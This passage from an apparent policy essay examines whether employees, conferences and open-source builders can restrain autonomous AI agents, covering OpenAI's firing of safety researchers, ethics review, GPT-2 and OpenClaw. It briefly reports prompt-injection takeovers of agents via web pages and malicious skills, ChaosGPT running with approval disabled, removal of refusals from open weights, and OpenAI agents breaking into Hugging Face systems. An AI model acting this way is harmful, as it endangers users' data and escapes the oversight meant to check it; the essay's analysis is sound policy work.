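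The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, which he said was his job, and nobody put that reason in writing.

Balesni had been trying to get several companies to promise to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak and colleagues write in their letter that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents, kept his managers informed and believed senior executives supported the work.

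Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's inbox, which OpenAI had given her for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, told the executive within minutes.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it was not punishing dissent. The three researchers counted 394 OpenAI employees who signed the July statement, and the company's chief scientist called for a slowdown. On 11 September Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Open criticism was common there, and most critics kept their jobs. A company also has good reason to protect technical details. According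 to Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

But OpenAI has given the public no way to check its account. It told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that the violations went beyond the three employees' work with an outside evaluator, which suggests this work was at least part of the complaint. If so, Korbak's version of his dismissal may be true but incomplete.

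Their former colleagues may become more cautious without knowing who is right. Someone who works with METR now knows that three people lost their jobs over the handling of information, but not exactly what they did wrong. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to write clear rules for working with outside safety groups. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

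This caution could be especially harmful to agreements between companies. Anyone can sign a public statement without revealing a secret, but engineers who want rival laboratories to keep their models monitorable have to discuss how those models work. Each side also needs to know that the other is willing to give something up, which is the common knowledge Chwe studied. Staff who can't tell which conversations might get them fired will probably have fewer of them.

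### What whistleblower law protects

The researchers probably could not have relied on whistleblower law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that California law protects employees who disclose information to the government, to law enforcement or within their own company, but not those who disclose it to the press or to private organisations such as METR. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect those disclosures, though he withheld judgement on the firings because he didn't know what the employees had shared. There is a reasonable case for his view, since a company could hardly keep secrets if its staff were free to pass them to any group that worked on safety.

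California's SB 53 might have protected Korbak or Balesni if they had reported a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general. It would not have protected them for working with outsiders on problems that OpenAI already knew about, which is what they say they were doing.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 that would protect employees in the United States who report AI dangers to regulators, Congress or their managers. European law goes somewhat further. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive can also protect people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger.

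All of these laws protect people who report something. Nadia, the engineer whose manager told her to remove an agent's approval step, would get little help from them if she simply refused. California protects employees who refuse to break the law, but selling an agent that works without approval is generally legal, so her employer could dismiss her for declining to build one. If legislators required approval for irreversible actions, she would be protected for refusing as well as for reporting, and much of the restraint that people hope a norm will provide would come from a statute.

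### How much research agents already do

Companies can weaken their staff's position without dismissing anyone if agents can do the staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) estimated that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had contributed fewer workdays than humans.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output for each human day. That is an overstatement, because OpenAI measured how much the agents worked, not how much useful research they produced. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes the better point that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

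Success rates are more informative. In November OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) estimated how often agents finished researchers' tasks without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

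Success rates for different kinds of work varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers spent up to $23,000 a day on agents, and that OpenAI still called humans central to AI development.

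Google DeepMind also reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still required a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The laboratory saw no significant acceleration in its overall progress. But the following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

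The 88% figure is weaker evidence of staff leverage than it looks, because someone who spends five minutes correcting an agent counts as contributing, just like someone who spends a day writing one change. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Even if every line still needed an engineer's attention, the company could produce as much code as before with an eighth of the engineers. It has chosen to produce more code instead, which keeps demand for engineers high for now.

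### Whether fewer researchers would have more power

Some employees already think automation is weakening their position. A Google DeepMind researcher said in May that shrinking headcounts had made it harder to mount the kind of resistance that ended Google's work on Maven. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, said companies wanted to redirect money into AI and thought AI might even replace engineers.

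Automating research could remove a check on leaders' decisions. Today, an executive who wants to release a reckless agent needs the cooperation of hundreds of people, any of whom might object, resign or call a regulator. If agents did most of the work, she would need far fewer people. The remaining staff might also notice less, because people who watch training runs are well placed to see a model misbehave, and monitoring is the work that OpenAI's agents do best.

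Staff may talk to one another less. OpenAI reported fewer posts in one of its main internal help channels and lower attendance at sessions where colleagues helped researchers fix their experiments. One team had stopped holding the sessions. Researchers presumably get faster answers from agents, but they lose a chance to find out what other teams are doing.

The opposing argument is that automation makes the remaining people more valuable. OpenAI wrote that as agents take over the easy tasks, those hardest to automate "will become the important bottlenecks to future progress". High-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents produced. In the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. If a laboratory relies on 250 people to direct thousands of agents, losing one of those people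 could stop a lot of work.

The hypothetical laboratory described earlier can illustrate when each side is right. Keeping human approval in a new agent would cost it $500 million, counting both lost sales and the cost of giving way to its staff.

| Situation | Researchers | Cost of each departure | Departures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000 | $4 million | More than 125 |
| Agents do three quarters of the work and can't do the rest | 250 | $16 million | More than 31 |
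| Agents can also cover for a researcher who leaves | 250 | $2 million | More than 250 |

When agents can't do the remaining work, 32 people would have to leave to stop the laboratory from going ahead, instead of 126. That is about the same share of the workforce, but 32 people can meet in one room and judge whether the others mean what they say. When agents can cover for anyone who leaves, the laboratory would go ahead even if all 250 resigned. In the elasticity example, this is like having a large pool of outsiders who can learn the job immediately.

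OpenAI's figures suggest that an engineer who mainly watches training runs has probably lost some bargaining power to automation, while one who writes the code that serves models to customers has kept more of it. AI success rates on longer tasks more than doubled in seven months, so the second engineer's advantage may not last.

A small group is also cheaper to buy off. If the laboratory offered a $15 million bonus to each person who threatened to leave, keeping 126 people before automation would cost $1.89 billion, so it would do better to keep the approval step. After automation, keeping 32 people would cost $480 million, slightly less than keeping the approval step, so the laboratory would pay the bonuses. Alex Turner feared this at Google. The remaining experts would probably be senior, hold the most shares and owe their positions to the executives they might need to oppose.

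If experts refused to work on one project, the company might simply do more of something else. In August, when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the computing power it gave to Astra-class training fell by 59% in a week. Its other models received 17% more, which made up about 85% of the reduction. OpenAI concluded that computing power "remains valuable and flexible" when new controls arrive. Refusing to work on one agent could likewise barely slow the company's overall work, unless the other projects also needed the people who refused.

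OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. Executives already make some of these decisions, so if these are the only tasks left to people, ordinary researchers will have little work to withhold. Staff who want a company to accept a binding limit on agents therefore have a reason to demand it while the company still needs them.

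## Conference and publication norms

University researchers cannot withhold labour from the frontier labs, but they help to run NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and other conferences where AI researchers build their reputations. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of the papers it received in 2021, and acceptances help young researchers get jobs. If reviewers turned down papers that introduced autonomous agents, fewer students would want to write them.

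### What a conference can do to an author

A conference can set rules for submission and refuse papers that ignore them. Reviewers can refer a paper to ethics specialists, and the programme chairs, who run the selection, can reject it. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook also lists heavier penalties for breaking its Code of Ethics. The conference can revoke a published paper, inform the author's institution and pass names to other conferences.

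NeurIPS makes little use of reputation to enforce ethical norms. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) promised not to label flagged papers publicly, and authors decide whether outsiders see the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. Colleagues may therefore never learn of a flag, so they can't express disapproval. Even when misconduct becomes public, Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, considers lost reputation a weak way to enforce an ethics code.

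Reviewers also usually see a paper only after its authors have built the system and run the experiments. NeurIPS lets authors post their work online before review, so thousands of people may have read a paper that the conference then rejects. After Asilomar, the NIH could take away a biologist's grant, but a conference can only reject a paper.

### From impact statements to a checklist

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 language model.

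About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. The share was about a quarter in theory and optimisation, and 2% in applied research. Authors used words meaning "positive" more often than words meaning "negative". Some examined the dangers of their work carefully, but authors had little incentive to do so, since a frank account of harm might put reviewers off.

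After a year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist because authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. One checklist question was whether authors had discussed possible negative effects. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found that only 32.9% of the 2021 papers discussed societal impact. In a random sample of 231 of these discussions, 26 proposed a way to reduce the harm, and five papers had put one into practice.

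Some authors in the sample argued that their paper added no dangers beyond those already present in their subfield. Ethics reviewers sometimes accepted this replaceability argument. One reviewer thought that a paper on an image generator shouldn't be rejected over possible misuse, because the problem wasn't unique to that kind of system. A reviewer could excuse almost any new agent in the same way.

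Checklists have not made authors much more thoughtful. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers at EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language processing. They judged that 53% of authors had dismissed the potential risks of their work. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations that authors had to give for answering "no" were empty, very brief or otherwise poor. About 6% of checklists contained contradictory answers.

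### How often ethics reviewers stop a paper

Ethics review is more demanding than a checklist because another person reads the work. But reviewers refer few papers for ethics review, and chairs very rarely reject a paper as a result.

| Conference | Submissions | Sent to ethics review | Outcomes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | More than 9,000 | 13 | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
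| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%) | Chairs recommended rejection or conditions for 4 dataset papers |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | No figure |

The 2020 figures cover only papers with strong technical reviews. They come from the conference's chairs, as quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021, which is hard to reconcile with the chairs' account of four rejections. The later totals come from NeurIPS (2023). Luccioni, Raji and colleagues gave a slightly higher count of 500 for 2022 in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (2022). They found no apparent ethical problem in 103 of the 419 main-track papers that reviewers had flagged.

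Other conferences flag more. NAACL (2021), another language-processing conference, sent 8% of its main-track papers to its ethics committee.

Reviewers disagree about which papers deserve an ethics flag. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two committees. One set of reviewers flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists, according to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021). If those proportions are typical, an author whose paper is flagged at one conference has a good chance of avoiding a flag at the next.

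*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examines what authors do after reviewers raise ethical concerns about a paper and it is rejected or withdrawn. ICLR publishes its reviews even for rejected papers, so the researchers could identify 2,498 submissions that reviewers had flagged, including 1,100 in 2026. They then traced 446 rejected or withdrawn papers to later public versions. In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the ethical concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed how they described it. Only 76, or 17%, had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing people's names from data or adding safety tests.

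Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. The study may understate the effect of flags, since it could not count projects that researchers abandoned. But its findings fit the sceptics' view that refusal moves work elsewhere. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, which would make it harder to escape an objection by changing conferences. They also want ethics review to begin before researchers collect data.

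None of these published accounts mentions a conference rejecting a paper for building an autonomous agent. Samy Bengio and colleagues list problems such as facial recognition, fake content, withdrawn datasets and poor treatment of the workers who label data. An unreported case is possible, because NeurIPS kept the ethics reviews of 215 rejected papers private that year. Still, if reviewers had a norm against building agents, the chairs would probably have had to explain it to authors.

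### The rules in 2026

Authors at NeurIPS must complete the checklist, but they don't have to include an impact section, and answering "no" to a question is usually not a reason for rejection. Ethics reviewers advise the main committee and cannot reject a paper, but the programme chairs can reject one on ethical grounds in extreme cases.

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics says that the conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. It also prohibits work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. Its guidance on other dangers is mostly that authors should consider the consequences and take precautions. An agent designed to break into strangers' computers might violate the Code, but a coding agent that runs all night without approval would not.

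ICML's 2026 review form also gives reviewers no obvious way to object to such an agent. The form, which appears in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), has an optional ethics flag with categories such as privacy, discrimination, legal compliance and inappropriate applications. A reviewer who agreed with Mitchell and colleagues that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents would probably have to select "Other".

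Some security and privacy conferences are stricter and require an ethics section in every paper. One person interviewed for *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) said the worst problems come from papers whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to their work. Someone who thinks of an agent as a convenience for programmers could easily make that mistake. But interviewees had mixed feelings about the requirement, and strict enforcement with little guidance may produce vague statements.

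There is a good argument for leaving agents off the list of forbidden subjects. Researchers who study how agents deceive people or escape their restrictions usually have to build some, so a ban would stop them too. The Computational Complexity post also warns of a fine line between enforcing ethics and rejecting papers because reviewers dislike the questions they ask. A conference could avoid both problems by accepting agent papers on condition that the authors describe the safeguards they tested and release the agent with approval switched on.

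### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-2

Under the NeurIPS Code, authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. OpenAI tried to establish a stronger version of this norm in 2019. That February it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text convincingly for several paragraphs. Researchers commonly published such models in full, but OpenAI released only a small version, with 117 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and kept back the full version, which had 1.5 billion. It worried that people would use the full version to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse.

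OpenAI called the decision an experiment. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but it hoped a delay would give people time to study the risks and would start a discussion about publication norms. It released a version with 345 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. Meanwhile it worked with outside researchers to study misuse and ways to detect text written by the model. In November it released the full version, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

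Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science. Others suspected a publicity stunt. Critics also pointed out that academics couldn't examine the danger without access to the model. The lack of misuse did not show whether the delay had worked or the model had never been very dangerous.

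Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own copy of GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but decided not to after talking to OpenAI. He doubted that GPT-2 itself was dangerous, but he didn't want to undermine the first attempt at a norm that might matter for later models. His restraint meant giving up the credit for months of work, though this is the example of only one student.

Other developers released similar models anyway. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, released a model the same size as the one OpenAI was withholding, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. In September, Salesforce released a slightly larger one. As with Joliot's paper on fission, one group's refusal to hold back would have been enough to defeat the attempt at restraint.

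OpenAI soon replaced staged release with a more profitable approach. When it introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it sold access through its own servers and never released the model itself. This made money and let OpenAI block abusive customers, which served the purpose of the GPT-2 experiment. Other leading companies now sell their best models in the same way. A company that withholds a model for profit would do so without any norm, so the practice is weak evidence of what a norm can achieve. Companies whose business favoured open release, such as Meta with its Llama models, published theirs.

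The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other technology companies founded in 2016, tried to write down the norm the field lacked. In its 2021 guidance on responsible publication, it asked researchers to disclose more about the possible consequences of their work and to discuss them routinely. It asked research leaders to consider harms earlier in a project and commend staff who identified them. It also asked conferences to consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

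The Partnership's advice is sensible, and NeurIPS already followed some of it. But the Partnership could not penalise anyone who ignored it. A laboratory could also follow all the advice and still publish complete instructions for a dangerous agent, as long as it discussed the dangers.

### Why the leading companies publish less

The leading companies once presented much of their research at conferences. In 2020, 39% of NeurIPS papers had at least one author from industry, and more than 16% had one from Google's parent company, Alphabet. The companies' researchers still publish, but the companies now withhold much of what would help a competitor.

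OpenAI left the model's size, design and training details out of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The Washington Post reported that year that Jeff Dean had told Google's researchers to share their work only after the company had turned it into products. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

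Anthropic gave a different reason in 2023, saying it generally did not publish research on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. The reason may be sincere, but the policy also protects Anthropic's products, so outsiders can't tell how much the company would sacrifice to keep it. An AI company that withholds research loses some credit, as Joliot's team would have in 1939, but unlike that team it probably gains money.

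Former DeepMind staff told the Financial Times that the company's restrictions on publishing had contributed to some departures, since researchers build their careers on publications. But employees who accept the restrictions, or whose pay makes up for them, have much less reason to care which papers a conference will take. A company can also sell an agent without submitting anything to reviewers. If NeurIPS refused all papers on autonomous agents, universities would be affected first, and the companies that build the most capable agents would hardly have to change their plans.

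### What mathematicians have managed to change

Mathematicians have had more success with a norm that takes little effort to follow, disclosing AI contributions to papers. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026), about half of new mathematics papers did so by late November. The norm spread partly through personal effort. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, describes opening every new paper in two branches of mathematics over five days in September to check for an AI statement. He also set out to write politely to some authors about their responsibility to report how they worked.

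Disclosure takes a few sentences. Kretschmer (2026) begins *On AI Disclosures* by saying that he used a model to check facts and find words he had forgotten, and that he wrote the text himself. He wants journals and conferences to make detailed disclosure compulsory, so he evidently doesn't think voluntary disclosure is enough. The figure of one half doesn't measure compliance, because some of the other authors used no AI and some may have used it without saying so. Even full disclosure doesn't limit how much of the work an author can give to AI.

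NeurIPS already expects authors to describe their use of agents when it is an important part of the method. It and other conferences could also ask authors who release an agent to state which actions need a person's approval by default. Authors would probably comply, and readers would learn which agents lacked safeguards, but the rule would not require anyone to add them.

Mathematicians have had much less influence over the companies. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which proposed rules that *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) describes as meant to keep AI from overpowering humans in mathematics. Quanta reports that the declaration's thousands of signers reserve credit for humans. OpenAI nevertheless publishes its papers under the company's name, and Anthropic lists Claude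 as the author.

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced that its model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, Tao (2026) announced a declaration signed by him and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks in a race, because the purpose of solving them is to understand something.

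The companies carried on, and on 23 November, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of the same result, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. A famous proof is good advertising, and a company that stopped would leave the next one to its rival. Journals could do little about this even if every editor agreed with the medallists, because both companies supplied versions of their proofs for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, and so could show that the proofs were correct without journal referees.

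## Open-source and hobbyist agent builders

Conferences can reject papers, but people who build agents at home have no reason to submit any. They also don't need an employer or training in AI. One of the most popular agents of 2026 began as a weekend project, so people who doubt that norms can restrain the companies can argue that if the frontier labs hold back, hobbyists will build the agents instead.

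### How to build an agent

A simple agent consists of a model, some tools and a loop. The builder can pay a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic for each request to its model, or download an open-weight model and run it herself. The tools are ordinary functions in her program, such as one that reads a file or sends an email.

A model can't open a file by itself. Ball (2025), in *How to Build an Agent*, compares using a tool to asking a friend to wink when she wants you to raise your arm. The builder tells the model which tools exist. When the model wants one, it replies with the tool's name and the details, such as which file to read. The program runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which either asks for another tool or finishes. In outline, the loop looks like this:

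```
history = [goal]
while True:
    reply = ask_model(history, tools)
    history.append(reply)
    if not reply.tool_calls:
        break
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        result = run(call) if user_approves(call) else "refused"
        history.append(result)
```

The "history" list is the agent's memory. The model receives only what the program sends it, so the program has to send the whole list every time. To keep information between tasks, the program can save notes to a file and load them at the start of the next one.

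Part of the eighth line prompts the user for approval. People want companies to keep this step, but anyone who runs the program can delete it.

A working agent needs only a little more code than this. Ball's has fewer than 400 lines, and he calls most of them boilerplate. A tutorial from O'Reilly, the technical publisher, uses 131 lines of Python to build a general-purpose agent that can sort files, rename photos and install software. Almost all of an agent's ability comes from the model, so a builder who switches to a newer model gets a better agent without rewriting the loop.

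### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a game developer named Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, which gave the model a goal and let it choose its own steps. Around the same time, a venture capitalist named Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI, a short script that kept a to-do list. The model did the first task, added new tasks based on the result, and reordered the list. Within weeks AutoGPT had more than 100,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. But the models were too weak for either program to finish much, and both programs often got stuck repeating steps. AutoGPT asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn this off.

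Peter Steinberger, an experienced developer, started OpenClaw in November 2025, by which time models were much better. It runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp, and can use the user's files, email and calendar. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), it can also extend itself by rewriting its own code or installing "skills", which are add-ons written by other people.

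By 26 August 2026, OpenClaw had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks (copies that other people can develop separately), according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). Stars show interest more than use. *ASTELD* (2026), a study of agent frameworks, gives better evidence of use, citing reports of about 500,000 copies running on computers that anyone could reach over the internet. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) found that commercial agents often imitate or directly copy open-source projects like OpenClaw.

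*OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026) quotes Steinberger as wanting "to have fun and inspire people", and his next aim was an agent that his mother could use. He joined OpenAI in February 2026 to build it, and OpenClaw moved to a foundation. *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI will support the foundation. Other contributors just wanted to solve a problem. Vincent Koc, the foundation's chief architect, told GitHub that many of the first-time contributions the project accepted came from people who weren't developers.

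Open-source and hobbyist agent builders don't seem hostile to safety. Steinberger wrote that an agent for everyone would need much more thought about how to build it safely. But people who enjoy building agents, and whose users enjoy using them, have little reason to stop.

### Security problems

An agent that can read its owner's email and use her passwords is worth attacking. Oasis Security found that a malicious web page could take control of an OpenClaw agent while its owner was browsing, even if she installed nothing, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026). ASTELD counts more than 100 security advisories within five months of OpenClaw's sudden success, and cites reports that attackers could have directly taken over more than 15,000 of the copies exposed to the internet.

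Attackers also used skills to reach users. In February 2026 the company Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's official registry, and found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them from one campaign, according to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* (2026). ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes how some posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media, with instructions that tricked users into installing software that stole passwords. Carelessness was more common than malice, and Cisco found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 publicly available agent skills.

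OpenClaw's maintainers, who decide what goes into the official version, responded quickly by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check every skill. ClawHub now approves skills rated harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans them all daily. The maintainers admit that this is "not a silver bullet", because a well-hidden instruction could still get through, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). OpenClaw also appointed a lead security adviser and promised to publish a threat model.

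The maintainers found it hard to decide what the agent should be allowed to do by default. Tighter restrictions drew complaints from users, and looser ones risked security incidents. The maintainers make no money from extra users, yet they face much the same pressure as a company to make the agent convenient.

Their efforts did not fix the wider problem. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites tests of six agents of this kind, including OpenClaw, all of which had serious vulnerabilities. It also cites 2026 guidance in which cybersecurity agencies from several countries classed such frameworks as critical routes for attack.

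### Which rules reach hobbyists

Maintainers can reject a contribution. Because so many people now submit agent-written code, Steinberger asks contributors for the transcript of their conversation with the agent and for screenshots showing that they tested the result. "We care if you actually thought about this feature," he told GitHub. Reputation was easy to fake. The project gave badges for accepted contributions, and some people copied other contributors' work to earn them.

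These rules concern the quality and security of the code and barely address how much the agent may do alone. If the maintainers required approval for every irreversible action, anyone who disliked the rule could fork the project and remove it. Still, most people never change default settings, so the maintainers' choice would affect many users.

GitHub and Hugging Face can remove code and models from their sites, but they use this power narrowly. In March 2021 GitHub took down a researcher's demonstration of an attack on Microsoft's email software. Other security researchers objected, and GitHub rewrote its rules to allow such material unless it supported actual attacks. Such a rule plainly allows general-purpose agents. The sites also receive too many uploads to inspect closely. Hugging Face gained about two million repositories in the first ten months of 2026, or more than 6,000 a day, according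 to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

Some developers have tried to restrict use through licences. In 2022 BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its BLOOM language model under a licence that forbade uses including fully automated decision-making that damages a person's legal rights. That ban comes close to a limit on autonomy. But the standard definition of open source, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) sets out, rules out licences that discriminate against any field of activity, so many open-source developers reject such restrictions on principle. The makers of the strongest open-weight models have mostly not used them. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, lists models such as GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as unrestricted.

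Compliance is difficult to measure because people who ignore a licence don't usually announce it. In 2024, however, researchers linked to the Chinese army described adapting Meta's Llama model for military intelligence, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta called this unauthorised but had no way to take the model back. Later that year Meta relaxed the restriction itself, allowing American defence agencies to use Llama.

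Professional discipline is even harder to apply to hobbyists. A hobbyist has no employer who could dismiss her and no licence to lose, and the most detailed proposal for licensing AI engineers would exempt open-source projects. Hobbyists are also often anonymous, which leaves researchers who disapprove with nobody to criticise. In April 2023, for example, an unidentified person switched off AutoGPT's approval step, told the agent to destroy humanity and called it ChaosGPT. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but did no damage.

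Norms can have more effect when the builder is publicly known. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained a model on posts from a notoriously hateful message board and let it post there. Hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning this, and Hugging Face blocked downloads of the model, though some people already had copies. Steinberger and the other leading maintainers of OpenClaw are also public figures, and several work for established companies. Norms could influence them much as they influence other engineers, and could therefore affect the default settings of a very popular agent.

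### The case for open models

Defenders of open models see hobbyists as people using a technology that would otherwise belong to a few companies, not as a weakness in other people's safety plans. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who use a phone offline to diagnose diseased cassava leaves.

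On 24 July 2026, Microsoft published a letter making this case to the American government, while officials were reportedly considering a ban on companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, as well as GitHub, Hugging Face and OpenClaw. The sites best placed to moderate hobbyists had therefore publicly supported openness.

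The signers argue that a start-up or a university can build on an open model without paying frontier prices for every task, and that customers avoid being locked into a single provider. On safety, they argue that a closed model can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while many people can examine an open one and fix its weaknesses. They add that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. The signers accept that a developer loses control of its model after releasing the weights, and that modified copies are hard to trace.

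Open-source builders can point to Hugging Face, which used an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems that summer, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its methods in a week.

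Anthropic did not sign, and three days later it published its own position (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Anthropic (2026) denied ever asking for a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities a public good. But Amodei, who wrote the response, doubted that wide access always helps defenders more than attackers. He thought biology might be the worst case, since a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wanted compulsory safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and conceded that the tests would work only if China took part.

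Both sides have commercial interests. Many of the signers sell chips, cloud computing or products that run on open models. Anthropic sells a closed model, and according to The Next Web, the White House has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building its open-weight Kimi K3 by training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a method called distillation.

### Whether hobbyists would defeat restraint

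Whether a norm works depends on what it is meant to prevent. A norm meant to reduce accidents, such as agents deleting people's files, can work without covering everyone. A company that keeps approval steps on by default protects its own customers, whatever a hobbyist does to her copy of OpenClaw. But if the danger is an agent that could do enormous harm by itself, one builder who ignores the norm may be enough to cause that harm.

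But a hobbyist can write the loop and can't train the model. She depends on the few companies that can, and Steinberger gave access to "the very latest models and research" as one of the things his next agent would need. Companies that rent out their models can watch for misuse and cut customers off. Open-weight models don't allow this. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains, anyone who has the weights can usually train away a model's refusals, and the developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

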